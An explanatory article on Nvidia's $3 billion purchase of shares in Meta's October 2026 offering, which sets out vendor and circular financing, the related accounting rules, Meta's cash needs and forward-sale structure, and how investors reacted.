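# Nvidia's $3 billion purchase of Meta shares and the debate over circular financing in AI

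## How a supplier can finance its own customers

On October 26, 2026, the chipmaker Nvidia announced that it would invest $3 billion in a share offering by Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram and one of Nvidia's largest customers. The same announcement included Meta's plans to install more Nvidia hardware in its data centers. Investors had been asking for over a year how much of the demand for AI chips is real if the companies that sell them also help their customers pay for them, and the deal revived that question.

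In vendor financing, a seller helps fund its customer's purchases through a loan, share purchase or guarantee. A carmaker, for example, might lend a driver the money to buy one of its cars. Circular financing is vendor financing seen as a loop in which money leaves the supplier as an investment and returns to it as sales, directly or through other firms. The two terms often describe the same deal, but people who call it "vendor financing" tend to be thinking of the customer's need for funds, while those who call it "circular" are usually worried about the supplier's sales figures. Kahn (2025) says in *Nvidia's $100 billion OpenAI investment raises eyebrows and a key question* that the practice exists to some degree in many industries, but that in AI it may give investors an inflated idea of true demand.

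### Who sells and who buys

In *Should we worry about AI's circular deals?*, the economics writer Smith (2025) describes a three-link supply chain in which chipmakers sell to cloud providers, which rent computing power to AI companies. For example, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, pays Microsoft for computing, and Microsoft pays Nvidia for the hardware. Some AI companies are now trying to bypass the cloud providers and build their own capacity.

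Nvidia is the dominant seller of AI chips, and AMD is its best-known rival. Nvidia's revenue was $115.8 billion in the quarter to October 25, 2026, including $107.6 billion from data centers. According to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), $60.1 billion of the data center revenue came from "hyperscale" customers, which Nvidia defines as the public clouds and the world's largest consumer internet companies. The remaining $47.5 billion came from AI cloud companies, industrial firms and other enterprises. AI cloud companies, such as CoreWeave, Nebius and IREN, buy AI chips and rent out their computing power.

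The two groups differ most in how easily they can raise money. On its August earnings call, Nvidia (2026) put the five largest hyperscalers' capital expenditure, mainly on data centers and chips, at nearly $800 billion for 2026. Most of these companies have large profits and good credit. AI clouds and AI model developers are generally younger and have weaker credit, and they receive much of the supplier support in this dispute. Nvidia's $3 billion investment in Meta looked odd partly because Meta belongs to the richer group.

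### Four forms of support

A supplier can buy the customer's shares. The customer receives cash that it does not have to repay, and the supplier becomes a part owner. In its filing for the quarter ending July 26, Nvidia (2026) reported equity investments of $99 billion and commitments to invest another $25 billion. It spent $42.4 billion on equity securities in the first half of its fiscal year, up from $1.2 billion in the same period a year earlier. Some of that money went to companies that are not customers, such as firms that finance infrastructure.

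A supplier can also lend to its customers, either by giving them cash or by shipping goods and waiting for payment. Telecom equipment makers relied heavily on such loans around 2000. Nvidia generally requires payment shortly after delivery, but it has given some investment-grade buyers between 90 days and a year to pay. Partly because of those terms, the amount customers owed Nvidia rose from $38.5 billion to $63.1 billion in six months. Lenders are repaid before shareholders if a customer goes bankrupt, so a loan is safer than a stake in the same company, but its return is limited to interest.

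With a guarantee, the supplier promises to pay a customer's lease or debt if the customer does not. The supplier pays nothing when it signs, and landlords and lenders become willing to accept a customer they would otherwise turn away or charge more. Nvidia put its maximum exposure under guarantees at $108.5 billion, including $105 billion it signed in August 2026 to support data center leases for OpenAI. It has also made a $36 billion commitment to buy computing capacity that certain AI cloud companies fail to sell to others. This commitment protects the income those companies use to repay their debt, although it is not formally a debt guarantee.

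Even a plain share purchase can work a little like a guarantee. Kahn reports that startups financing data centers have had to borrow at rates as high as 15 percent, while an established corporation such as Microsoft might pay 6 to 9 percent, and that Nvidia's backing brought some of the startups close to the lower range. Jay Goldberg, an analyst at Seaport Global Securities, compared the effect to parents co-signing a mortgage.

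A supplier can also give its customer warrants, which are rights to buy the supplier's shares at a set price if stated conditions are met. According to *ASU 2025-04* (2025), a standard from the US accounting rule-setter FASB, such warrants often vest (become usable) once the customer has bought a specified amount. If the supplier's share price has risen by then, the customer can buy shares at the set price and sell them at the market price, and the gain offsets part of what it paid for the chips. In effect, the supplier's existing shareholders pay for a discount to the customer, because each of them then owns a smaller part of the company. AMD made such an arrangement with OpenAI in October 2025.

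### Why a supplier would do it

A supplier's obvious motive for financing its customers is faster growth. Nvidia argues that AI clouds and model developers have strong demand for computing but cannot get the long-term contracts and investment-grade financing they need to build, and it acknowledges that this shortage could slow its own revenue. A bank that lends a customer $100 to buy chips earns interest, whereas a supplier with Nvidia's margins earns about $75 of gross profit on the sale, so the supplier can accept a risk of default that the bank could not justify. The supplier may also understand the customer's business better, and it knows what the chips would sell for if it had to take them back.

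Financial support also helps a supplier keep its customers. In return for the August guarantees, the OpenAI site will use only Nvidia's AI hardware, with limited exceptions. A customer whose warrants vest as it buys has a similar reason not to switch to a rival. If the customer prospers, the supplier shares in the gain through its stake or by contract. Under its agreements with certain AI clouds, for example, Nvidia can receive part of what they earn from other customers.

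### An example with $10

Suppose a supplier pays $10 for new shares in a customer. Because a large, well-informed company has invested, lenders lend the customer $20. The customer spends all $30 on the supplier's chips, which cost $7.50 to make. The supplier's gross margin is 75 percent, close to the 74.8 percent that Nvidia reported in November 2026. This example leaves out taxes, overheads and interest.

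The supplier has paid $10 for the shares and $7.50 to make the chips, and has received $30 for the chips, so it has $12.50 more cash. It reports revenue of $30 and a profit of $22.50. The profit is $10 more than the cash gain because the supplier records the shares as an asset. Of the $30 in revenue, $10 is the supplier's own money and $20 comes from lenders, who might have refused to lend it or charged much more interest if the supplier had not invested first.

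If the customer succeeds, it rents out the chips, repays the $20 and grows, and the supplier's stake in it rises in value from $10 to $25. The supplier records a $15 gain on top of its profit from the sale. It probably also gets another order, which the customer may be able to pay for without help.

If the customer fails because it cannot rent out the chips for enough to service its debt, the lenders seize the chips and sell them for $12, which is $8 less than they are owed. Shareholders are paid only after lenders, so they receive nothing, and the supplier writes its $10 stake down to zero. The $30 stays in the supplier's past revenue because it delivered the chips and the customer paid for them.

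| | Just after the sale | Customer succeeds | Customer fails |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Revenue reported | $30 | $30 | $30 |
| Change in supplier's cash | +$12.50 | +$12.50 | +$12.50 |
| Value of the shares it holds | $10 | $25 | $0 |
| Total profit to date | $22.50 | $37.50 | $12.50 |

In the last column, the customer has collapsed and its lenders have lost money, but the supplier is still $12.50 ahead. When the customer fails, the supplier's profit is its margin times the sale, minus its stake, or 0.75 × $30 − $10 here. It would break even at a margin of one third and lose money below that. A supplier with high margins can afford quite a few bad investments in its customers if each one brings in a sale several times its size.

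The form of support matters as much as the margin. If the supplier had also guaranteed the $20 loan, it would have had to cover the lenders' $8 loss, and its profit would have fallen to $4.50. Its profit would also have been $4.50 if it had lent the customer the whole $30 and recovered $12 from the chips. With a margin of 40 percent instead of 75, it would have lost $6 under either arrangement.

The ratio in the example is plausible. When Nvidia announced a plan in September 2025 to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, New Street Research estimated that every $10 billion invested would bring Nvidia $35 billion in chip purchases or lease payments, according to Kahn.

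### Lawful, properly accounted for, and still misleading

One form of circular dealing, called round-tripping, is illegal. Smith imagines two startups that secretly agree to buy advertising from each other. Both report higher revenue, neither earns a profit, and an investor who looks only at sales may fund them both. The secret collusion makes this fraudulent. In the $10 example, by contrast, the supplier announces its investment, the chips exist, and the customer wants them for its business.

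US accounting rules address the risk that a supplier is paying for its own sales. In general, a seller records revenue when it transfers the goods, at the amount it expects to be entitled to. But if it pays a customer who then returns the money through purchases, it must subtract the payment from revenue, unless it received something distinct in exchange and paid no more than fair value for it. Deloitte's *Consideration Payable to a Customer*, the accounting firm's guide to the rule, adds that companies should also consider payments outside the sales contract and use judgment to decide whether the two are economically linked.

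The rule is written for goods and services, but the same logic applies to shares. If the supplier pays $10 for shares worth $10, it has swapped one asset for another, and revenue stays at $30. If the shares were worth only $6, the extra $4 would in effect be a discount, and revenue should be $26. Warrants granted to a customer to encourage purchases are a clearer case, because the supplier gets only the sale in return. Deloitte explains that the supplier deducts their grant-date value from revenue. The supplier must also deduct any fee it pays a finance company to get the customer a cheaper loan.

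Nvidia also keeps gains on the shares out of revenue. It books them under "Other income", so a reader of the accounts can separate them from chip sales fairly easily. The gains came to $23.7 billion in the first half of Nvidia's fiscal year, about a sixth of its pre-tax income. Most were unrealized, meaning the shares had risen in value but Nvidia had not sold them.

It is much harder to separate the chip sales that depended on supplier money from those that did not. If two customers each receive $10 from the supplier and buy $30 of chips, the supplier correctly reports the same revenue from both. But if the first would have bought the chips anyway with its own funds, and the second could not have bought any, only the first purchase is evidence of demand that would survive if the support ended. An investor who assumes the $22.50 profit on the second sale will recur every year, and who pays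 20 times annual profit for a company, will overvalue the supplier by $450. The supplier also records revenue when the chips ship, while the write-down may come years later.

Longer chains make this worse. A supplier can invest in an AI company that rents computing from a cloud provider, which in turn buys the supplier's chips. The supplier may also own part of the cloud provider. Kahn points out that many of Nvidia's deals were individually too small for it to report in its financial filings, even where they might be significant together. The end user may not be one of the supplier's direct customers. Nvidia estimates that one unnamed "AI research and deployment company" contributed a meaningful amount of Nvidia's revenue by buying cloud services from its customers, but it gives no figure.

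## Meta's share sale and Nvidia's $3 billion purchase

Nvidia's $3 billion purchase was part of a much larger fundraising. On October 26, Meta launched share offerings worth about $35 billion and said it planned to sell up to $60 billion more starting in 2027. A company as profitable as Meta does not usually need to sell shares, and its reasons for selling them help determine whether Nvidia's money made any difference.

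### Why Meta sold shares

Meta (2026) reported revenue of $64.6 billion for the third quarter of 2026, 26 percent more than a year earlier, but its costs and expenses rose 68 percent. Operating income fell from $20.5 billion to $13.0 billion.

Meta's cash flow was weaker still, because a company pays for a data center as it builds it but spreads the cost over many years when it calculates profit. Meta's operations brought in $32.79 billion of cash in the quarter, and its capital expenditure was $34.91 billion. Its free cash flow, the difference between the two, was minus $2.12 billion.

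Meta could easily cover a gap of that size, since it held $82.45 billion in cash and marketable securities at the end of September. It had also been in surplus earlier in the year. Its operations generated $96.9 billion in the first nine months of 2026, against capital expenditure of $83.0 billion, according to figures from Meta's quarterly report cited in *Meta, Adding It Up* by the financial newsletter Cape Fear Advisors (2026).

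Meta expected to spend much more in the fourth quarter. Its forecast for 2026 capital expenditure was $135 billion to $145 billion, which implies $52 billion to $62 billion in the last three months. If operations brought in about $33 billion again, Meta would be short by $19 billion to $29 billion. These figures are rough, partly because the forecast includes principal payments on finance leases and the nine-month total may not.

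Meta had also signed about $355.7 billion of leases that had not yet begun, according to Cape Fear Advisors. They cover data centers, energy and space in other companies' facilities, with terms of up to 30 years. Meta had another $454.5 billion of contractual commitments that it cannot cancel. Of that, $121.4 billion falls due in 2027, more than its operations generated in the first nine months of 2026.

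Meta had already used some of the easier ways to find cash. It bought back no shares in those nine months, after spending $26.2 billion on buybacks in the same period of 2025, and it took on $24.9 billion of new debt. It could probably have borrowed more, because its credit ratings of Aa3 and AA- are the fourth-highest grades on their scales. But leases are fixed obligations much like debt, while Meta never has to repay money it raises by selling shares. Bob Lang, founder of the options-trading service Explosive Options, doubted that AI companies could keep borrowing so much in the debt market, according to MarketWatch's *Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom could buy Meta shares* (2026).

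Meta's credit is strong enough that weaker companies rely on it. It has guaranteed up to $41.4 billion to two data center ventures that it does not consolidate in its accounts, in case the facilities turn out to be worth less than an agreed amount. It has also promised to buy up to $14.72 billion of cloud capacity over five years, minus whatever the provider sells to others. Nvidia has made similar promises to certain AI cloud companies.

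### The parts of the raise

Meta's plan had three parts, and by the end of October investors had agreed to buy only the first two.

| Part | Amount | Status in late October | When Meta receives the cash |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Class A common shares | $25 billion | Priced at $625 a share | By November 19, 2027 |
| Mandatory convertible preferred stock | $12.5 billion | Priced at $50 per depositary share | When that offering closes |
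| At-the-market sales of Class C shares | Up to $60 billion | Proposed, with no agreement signed | As Meta sells them, from 2027 |

Class A shares are Meta's ordinary listed shares, with one vote each. Meta first offered $22.5 billion of them and then raised the amount to $25 billion, or 40 million shares.

Mandatory convertible preferred stock pays a fixed dividend and turns into common shares on a set date. The number of common shares each holder gets usually depends on the market price at that time, within limits. Meta divided each preferred share into 20 depositary shares and offered 250 million of those at $50 each, to raise $12.5 billion. The underwriters, the banks that sell the offering to investors, also expected a 30-day option to buy another 37.5 million depositary shares, which would raise almost $1.9 billion more.

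The third part is an at-the-market program, which lets a company sell new shares gradually on the open market. Meta would use it to sell Class C shares, which carry no votes and did not yet exist when Meta announced the plan. Meta's board approved the new class on October 19, and holding companies of Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's founder and chief executive, gave the shareholders' consent the next day. Meta's *Schedule 14C Information Statement* (2026) gives those companies' voting power as about 56.1 percent and lists raising capital among the uses of the new shares. Selling nonvoting shares lets Meta raise money without reducing Zuckerberg's control.

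Meta's new share class takes effect on January 19, 2027, according to its *Form 8-K* (2026). Meta will then give existing shareholders one nonvoting Class C share for every Class A or Class B share they own. If Nvidia still holds its Meta shares then, it will have twice as many. Each share will represent a smaller part of the company, so the distribution will not make shareholders richer, and Meta's later share price will not be directly comparable with the $625 that investors paid in October.

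Reports of the total differ because Meta enlarged the first part within a day. Dow Jones' *Meta Plans $35 Billion Stock Offering to Power AI Buildout* (2026) gave $95 billion, the sum of $22.5 billion, $12.5 billion and $60 billion. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Meta Eyes Record $97.5 Billion Equity Raise to Fund AI Expansion* (2026) gave $97.5 billion, which includes the increase in common stock. Both totals include the full $60 billion program, for which Meta had not signed an agreement or settled the terms. Meta had priced $37.5 billion and would receive only a third of that at the start.

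### How the forward sale works

Meta sold the common shares through forward sale agreements. Under such a contract, banks sell borrowed shares to investors now, and the company delivers new shares and receives its cash later. EconoTimes' *Meta Prices $25 Billion Class A Offering at $625 Per Share* (2026) describes the terms, which work as follows:

1. Meta signs contracts with two "forward purchasers", Morgan Stanley Capital Services and Goldman Sachs. It agrees to deliver 40 million new Class A shares to them at a later date, and they agree to pay for the shares on delivery.
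2. The forward purchasers or their affiliates borrow existing Meta shares from investors who already own them.
3. They pass the borrowed shares to the underwriters, which sell them to the public at $625 each. The buyers pay $25 billion and own their shares from that day, but Meta receives nothing.
4. On one or more dates up to November 19, 2027, Meta issues the new shares, delivers them to the forward purchasers and collects about $24.9 billion before expenses.
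5. The forward purchasers use the new shares to repay the investors who lent them the old ones.

The banks take little risk on Meta's share price, because they have already sold 40 million shares at a known price and know that Meta will supply the replacements. Meta has in effect locked in the October price. It would collect about $24.9 billion at settlement whether the shares were then worth $20 billion (at $500 each) or $32 billion (at $800 each). This ignores the Class C distribution, for which the contracts would have to adjust. Such agreements usually also add some interest for the time the company waits, so the final amount may differ slightly.

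The delay suits Meta, which has plenty of money now but expects to need more. The sale adds no new shares until Meta settles, so existing shareholders' stakes do not shrink before then. Meta can collect the cash in stages as its data center bills arrive.

The forward sale also delays when Meta gets cash for the shares Nvidia bought. Meta expected the offering to close on October 29, 2026, when Nvidia would have paid its $3 billion. That money would have gone through the underwriters to the forward purchasers. Meta receives the corresponding cash only when it delivers new shares, which could be almost 13 months after Nvidia paid. If Meta settled in four equal steps, for example, each would bring in about $6.2 billion, including about $750 million corresponding to Nvidia's purchase.

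The delay weakens the simplest version of the circular financing argument, in which Nvidia gives Meta cash and Meta uses it to buy Nvidia's chips. Unless Meta settles early, none of Nvidia's money can pay for hardware that Meta buys in 2026. But Meta can still spend its existing cash more freely because it knows it can collect $24.9 billion within 13 months.

### What Nvidia and Meta promised

On October 26, before the sale, Meta disclosed that the chip companies Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom had given "indications of interest" in buying up to a combined $5 billion of Class A shares. Investors use an indication of interest to tell underwriters what they may want to buy, but it does not bind them. According to EconoTimes' *Meta Discloses About $35 Billion in Offerings* (2026), Meta did not say how much each company might buy and warned that any of them could buy a different amount or nothing. Cape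 Fear Advisors pointed out that the three would buy at the same price and on the same terms as other investors.

Nvidia then used firmer wording in its own announcement, writing that it "will invest $3 billion in Meta's equity offering". The timing probably explains the change. Meta (2026) published the prices of the offerings at 1:01 a.m. New York time on October 27, when it was still October 26 in California. The financial site 24/7 Wall St. listed Nvidia's announcement at 1:52 a.m. By then the underwriters had taken orders and Meta had fixed the price, so Nvidia would have known what it was buying.

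The rest of the announcement covered technology. Meta "intends to expand" its use of Vera Rubin, Nvidia's next generation of AI computing systems, and of the Vera CPU, the general-purpose processor in those systems. It will also deploy Spectrum-X, Nvidia's Ethernet equipment for connecting AI chips, and BlueField-4, a processor that takes over networking and data storage from other chips. The two companies plan to make Muse, Meta's family of AI models, and the assistant based on it run faster and more cheaply on Nvidia hardware. They will also consider using Nvidia's software for running AI agents safely and monitoring their behavior.

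Nvidia gave no number of chips, dollar value or delivery dates for any of this. Its announcement does not make the investment and the orders conditional on each other, and accounts of Meta's filing mention no such condition. The $3 billion appears in a separate sentence that begins "In addition". Some coverage went further. 24/7 Wall St.'s *NVIDIA Invests $3 Billion in Meta, Locking In Next-Gen Hardware Demand* (2026) described Meta as "committing" to expand its use of the new hardware, and Deutscher (2026), in *Nvidia, AMD to buy $4B in Meta shares*, presented the share purchases as part of expanded chip partnerships. But an intention to expand does not lock in demand, because Meta could buy less than Nvidia hopes without breaking any promise in the announcement.

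The two decisions could still be related without a written condition. Nvidia announced the investment and the hardware plans together, and large companies that deal with each other every day can understand what the other would like without a contract. Still, this deal differs considerably from others in the dispute. Nvidia's guarantees for OpenAI came with a near-exclusive hardware arrangement, and the warrant AMD gave Meta in February vests as Meta buys AMD's chips. Nvidia obtained no comparable published right over Meta's purchases.

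Meta was also planning to buy from Nvidia well before it sold any shares. In February 2026 the companies described a multiyear relationship in which Meta would use Nvidia's technology across its data centers and AI operations. The October announcement extended that plan. Nvidia's investment cannot have caused Meta to buy hardware it had already decided to buy under the February agreement, but neither company has published enough detail to separate the old plans from the new ones.

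Nvidia was to pay the same $625 a share as investors with nothing to sell to Meta, so it has no obvious overpayment to subtract from its revenue.

Neither company appears to have confirmed that the purchase was completed. It was due to close on October 29, subject to conditions, but offerings at this stage rarely fail. Nvidia's most recent quarter ended on October 25, the day before the announcement, so its balance sheet for that quarter could not include the shares. Nvidia's list of its US-listed shareholdings at the end of December, due in mid-February 2027, should show whether it owns them.

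### How much $3 billion is

At $625 a share, $3 billion buys 4.8 million shares. Nvidia did not say which part of the offering it would buy, but it almost certainly meant Class A shares, because the suppliers' indications of interest were for those. Since Zuckerberg's Class B shares carry ten votes each, Nvidia would have less than 0.1% of Meta's votes, too few to influence what Meta buys.

The investment is small next to almost everything else in the two companies' finances.

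| Compared with | Amount | Nvidia's $3 billion as a share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Meta's Class A offering | $25 billion | 12% |
| Class A and preferred offerings together | $37.5 billion | 8% |
| Meta's cash and securities, end of September | $82.45 billion | 3.6% |
| Nvidia's revenue, quarter to October 25 | $115.8 billion | 2.6% |
| Meta's expected capital expenditure in 2026 | $135 billion to $145 billion | About 2% |

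At its third-quarter rate of capital expenditure, Meta would spend $3 billion in about eight days.

The investment is harder to compare with what Meta pays Nvidia, because neither company publishes that figure. Meta accounted for about 9 percent of Nvidia's revenue, according to an estimate from February 2026. If that percentage still holds, Meta buys about $10.4 billion of Nvidia's products a quarter, or $3.5 billion a month, and Nvidia's investment equals about 26 days of those purchases. The percentage may have changed since the estimate as other customers grew, but even if it had halved, $3 billion would be less than two months of purchases.

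By the same estimate, Meta's orders depend little on this money. If Meta waits until November 2027 to settle the forward sale, it will have bought more than $40 billion of Nvidia's products before it receives Nvidia's $3 billion. Even if the cash came sooner, Meta would have to pay for nearly all of those products from other sources.

Nvidia's participation could have helped Meta less directly, by making other investors more willing to buy. Before Meta set the price, investors learned that three large suppliers might buy as much as $5 billion of the stock, more than a fifth of the $22.5 billion that Meta first planned to raise in common shares. But even if the suppliers bought the full $5 billion, other investors still had to put up $20 billion at the same price. If Nvidia had stayed away and nobody had replaced it, Meta would have raised $22 billion from the common shares, only slightly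 less than it first sought. Meta already held about 27 times Nvidia's $3 billion in cash and securities.

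## How investors and commentators received the purchase

Meta's shares fell on the first two trading days of the sale, and Nvidia's rose on both. It is hard to tell from these moves what investors thought of Nvidia's $3 billion purchase, because Meta had announced its earnings, a large legal charge, a new share class and the sale within a week. Some commentators saw the purchase as circular financing spreading to one of the world's richest companies.

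### The week before the sale

Meta's shares were falling before it asked investors for money. They had reached a 52-week high of $777.59 on September 24, according to The Bull's *Meta Platforms Shares Fall Negative On Year* (2026).

On October 21, Meta reported revenue slightly above analysts' forecasts but earnings of $3.83 a share, below the roughly $5.70 they had expected. Jadeja (2026), in *Meta's Capital Raise Is Spooking Investors. What the Price Targets Say Now*, attributes the shortfall to a $9.89 billion charge for a settlement with state attorneys general. Without the charge, Meta would have earned $7.40 a share, and its operating income would have risen by about 11 percent instead of falling.

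Jadeja blames negative free cash flow for much of the selling that followed. Almazora (2026) reports in *Meta plots $95B stock offering as AI spending drains cash flow* that the shortfall was Meta's first in more than a decade, compared with a surplus of $10.63 billion a year earlier. Meta also raised the low end of its 2026 capital expenditure forecast from $130 billion to $135 billion.

Meta announced its new nonvoting shares the same day. On the earnings call, chief financial officer Susan Li said, "We don't have any specific financing plans to announce at this time." Investors could still guess that Meta would use the new shares to raise money, so some may have sold expecting an offering. Meta launched one five days later.

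An article on the deal in the Chinese business publication Caixin, *英伟达向Meta投资30亿元 AI循环交易延伸至美股七巨头* (2026), links to an October 23 report that Meta's shares had dropped nearly 7 percent. Jadeja put the loss at nearly 13 percent over about a week. The shares closed at about $642 on Friday, October 23.

### October 26 and 27

Meta announced the sale and its suppliers' interest before US markets opened on Monday, October 26. Its shares rose 1.6 percent in premarket trading, according to TechSpot's *Meta plans $95 billion stock offering to fuel AI spending* (2026). But they closed 1.9 percent lower at about $630, nearly 19 percent below their September high.

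The wider market rose that day. Kiplinger's *Stocks Start a Big Week With Solid Gains* links the rise to renewed enthusiasm for AI stocks after Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, filed to go public.

Overnight, Meta set the offer price at $625 and Nvidia confirmed its purchase. On Tuesday Meta's shares fell another 1.6 percent to $620. The financial journalist 杨 pointed out in *Meta 250亿美元股票发行获5倍超额认购，超半数分配给长期投资者及现有股东* that this was below the offer price. Everyone who had bought in the offering had a small paper loss. Nvidia's was about $24 million if it received all the shares it wanted.

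| | Monday, October 26 | Tuesday, October 27 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Meta | −1.9% | −1.6% |
| Nvidia | +2.4% | +0.8% an hour before the close |
| S&P 500 | +0.7% | +0.6% |
| Nasdaq Composite | +0.8% | +1.2% |

Over the two days, Meta trailed the S&P 500 by about five percentage points. Investors sold Meta while buying AI stocks in general.

Other chip companies gained more than Nvidia on Tuesday. Broadcom rose 4 percent and AMD 5.5 percent, according to Kiplinger's *Nasdaq Jumps 308 Points on Broadcom's Big Anthropic Deal*, which credits a $63 billion financing deal that Broadcom disclosed late on Monday. Xinhua's *U.S. stocks extend gains driven by tech rally* (2026) also cites an upgrade of Broadcom's stock by the investment firm D.A. Davidson. AMD announced its own $1 billion purchase of Meta shares that day, but Kiplinger attributes AMD's rise to the Broadcom news.

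The Broadcom deal is itself a form of supplier support. A company set up for the deal will use money from financial firms to buy Broadcom's AI chips and equipment, then lease them to Anthropic. Rick Schafer, an analyst at the investment bank Oppenheimer, said Broadcom is supporting the hardware's residual value (what it will be worth later) instead of investing cash upfront. Such support usually requires the supplier to cover part of the loss if the hardware is later worth less than agreed.

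Schafer thought the announcement should ease investors' fears about how companies will pay for the AI buildout. On the day Nvidia confirmed its investment in Meta, investors bid up the shares of another supplier that had just backed a customer in a deal 21 times as large. They do not seem to have seen supplier support as bad news in itself, at least when it made a large order easier to finance.

Investors were more worried about credit. *S&P 500 pulls within 1.2% of its all-time high* (Choe, 2026) describes weeks of sharp swings in AI stocks amid concern about how expensive it had become to borrow for data centers and chips. The AI cloud company CoreWeave was up 8.5 percent an hour before Tuesday's close, but by the end of that week, shares of CoreWeave, Nebius and IREN had each fallen at least 30 percent in October, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Nvidia's web of AI bets*.

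### Five times as many orders as shares

Institutional investors ordered far more Meta stock than was for sale. 杨 and *AMD to invest $1bn in Meta* (Dina, 2026) both cite a Bloomberg report, based on people familiar with the matter, that orders came to about five times the enlarged $25 billion offering of common shares, which would be about $125 billion. Orders for the $12.5 billion of convertible preferred stock were also several times the amount available.

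The underwriters, who collect orders, agree on a price with the company and decide how many shares each investor gets, gave more than half of the common shares in Meta's offering to long-term investors and existing shareholders. The 15 largest allocations made up about 70 percent of the offering, or $17.5 billion, an average of almost $1.2 billion each.

Nvidia was almost certainly among those 15 if it received its full $3 billion, and AMD probably was too with $1 billion. If so, the other 13 received about $13.5 billion, an average of just over $1 billion each, which made Nvidia's order about three times the size of a typical large one. It was unusual for a supplier to be on the list, but the amount was not out of scale with what big funds were buying.

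The order book also suggests that Meta could have sold the shares without its suppliers. Even if Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom had ordered the full $5 billion between them and then withdrawn, Meta would still have had about $120 billion of orders for $25 billion of stock.

That figure overstates real demand, because investors who expect to receive only part of what they ask for often ask for more than they want. If all $125 billion of orders had been genuine, investors would still have wanted another $100 billion of shares at $625. Their buying should have kept the stock from falling below that price on Tuesday, but it fell anyway. Some investors may also have ordered because they knew that three well-informed suppliers were interested. Still, even if the orders were inflated by a factor of four, Meta would have had enough without the suppliers.

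### Why the price moves are hard to read

Investors' reaction to Nvidia's purchase cannot be isolated in share prices, because other news always came out at the same time. The suppliers' interest became public together with the sale on Monday. Nvidia's confirmation and the offer price both came overnight, so investors reacted to both when regular trading began on Tuesday.

The offer price of $625 probably had a larger effect. It was 0.9 percent below Monday's close, and a share price often moves toward the price at which a company has just sold a large block of stock. A fall to the offer price would account for more than half of Tuesday's drop. Some buyers of convertible preferred stock also short the common shares as a hedge, which can push the price down further.

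Dilution, the most common explanation for a fall after a share sale, does not necessarily make each existing share worth less. Meta's quarterly profit and earnings per share imply that it has about 2.6 billion shares, so the 40 million new Class A shares would add about 1.5 percent, and the whole $97.5 billion plan about 6 percent at the same price. Existing shareholders will own a smaller part of Meta, but Meta will have more cash. If it sold the new shares at exactly the market price, each old share would be worth about the same as before.

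Meta sold the shares at 2.7 percent below Friday's close, which cost existing shareholders around $700 million, or 27 cents a share. The share price fell by about $22 over the next two days, far more than the discount can explain, so investors were most likely reacting mainly to what the sale implied about Meta's future. A shareholder who thinks Meta will earn a poor return on its data centers has reason to sell when Meta raises more money to build them. Meta's plan to sell up to $60 billion more in shares from 2027 gives that shareholder another reason.

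Any effect of Nvidia's money on the price would be tiny by comparison. If Nvidia's absence had forced Meta to sell the common shares for 1 percent less, Meta would have raised $250 million less, or about 10 cents per existing share. Nobody could detect that in a stock that had moved by about $10 or more on each of those days.

It is also hard to tell from Nvidia's own share price how investors received the purchase. Nvidia exchanged $3 billion in cash for shares worth about the same, so the purchase could matter to its investors mainly as a signal. Those who took it as a sign that Nvidia was propping up demand would have wanted to sell. On Tuesday, Nvidia's shares rose less than the technology sector, which gained 1.5 percent according to Xinhua. But shares in AMD, which was also buying Meta shares, rose much more than the sector. Nvidia's shares gained more on Monday, but Nvidia had not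 yet confirmed the purchase, and Anthropic's filing was lifting AI stocks that day.

### Doubts about Meta's spending

Much of the criticism of the sale would have applied even if no supplier had taken part. According to Almazora, analysts at the investment bank William Blair expected investors to keep questioning Meta's financing and the potential for it to raise more capital. Hoffman (2026) pointed out in *Meta announces $95B offering to fund AI* that Meta was issuing new stock for the first time since 2013, and saw the creation of nonvoting shares as a sign of the company's "rapacious need for cash".

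A large part of Meta's problem is that it is asking investors to pay for data centers before they can see much of what its AI businesses earn. Li said those businesses should begin to bring in additional revenue in 2027. TechSpot calculated that capital expenditure of $145 billion this year would exceed what Meta spent in 2024 and 2025 combined. The week before the sale, Ken Griffin, founder of the hedge fund Citadel, warned that investors were "almost certainly" in an AI bubble.

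Meta also had defenders. Jadeja rated the stock a "buy" with a target of $784, partly because it traded at 19 times expected earnings, compared with 23 for Alphabet, Google's owner, and 25 for Microsoft. Meta showed 10 percent more ads than before, and the average price of an ad had risen 14 percent. Alphabet, which is also profitable, sold stock for AI too. Almazora notes that it sold $84.75 billion of equity in June.

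This disagreement is about whether Meta will earn enough from its data centers. If it does not, Meta will probably buy fewer Nvidia chips, but Nvidia would face that risk even if it owned no Meta shares.

### Comments on the suppliers' purchases

Critics of the purchase itself focused on Nvidia investing in a customer that plans to install more of its hardware. Rob Thubron wrote in TechSpot's *Meta gets $3 billion from Nvidia* (2026) that this adds to the questions about circular financing.

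In Caixin, Gu Zhaowei called the purchase another in a series of circular deals led by chipmakers. Gu considered it important because Nvidia had not previously made such a deal with another member of the "Magnificent Seven", the large US technology companies Apple, Microsoft, Nvidia, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Tesla.

The orders for Meta's shares suggest that it had plenty of other willing investors and did not depend on Nvidia for funds. If one of the richest buyers of chips did depend on its supplier, the AI boom would be more fragile than it had seemed. Gu is right that the practice of suppliers funding their customers has reached a new kind of customer, but Meta needed the money less than the earlier ones did.

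The Bull reports that investors who were optimistic about Meta saw the hardware suppliers' interest as "meaningful validation", because it showed that these companies supported Meta's plans. The suppliers know more than most investors about what Meta is ordering and how quickly it is installing the equipment. But they also profit when Meta spends more, even if Meta's shareholders do not, so their confidence should count for less than a similar share order from an investor that sells nothing to Meta.

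The purchase can also be seen as a routine large order. Underwriters often try to line up a few big buyers early in a share sale to reassure other investors. Cape Fear Advisors noted that the suppliers would pay the same price on the same terms as everyone else, which fits this view. But a routine order would not explain why all three interested companies that Meta named were chip suppliers, or why Nvidia announced its order alongside a list of products Meta intends to use.

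The strongest argument that the purchase is unimportant is its small size. Meta buys roughly $42 billion of Nvidia's products a year, if the February estimate of its share of Nvidia's revenue still holds. Even if Meta spent the entire $3 billion in a single year on Nvidia orders it would not otherwise have placed, those orders would account for about 7 percent of Nvidia's sales to Meta that year.

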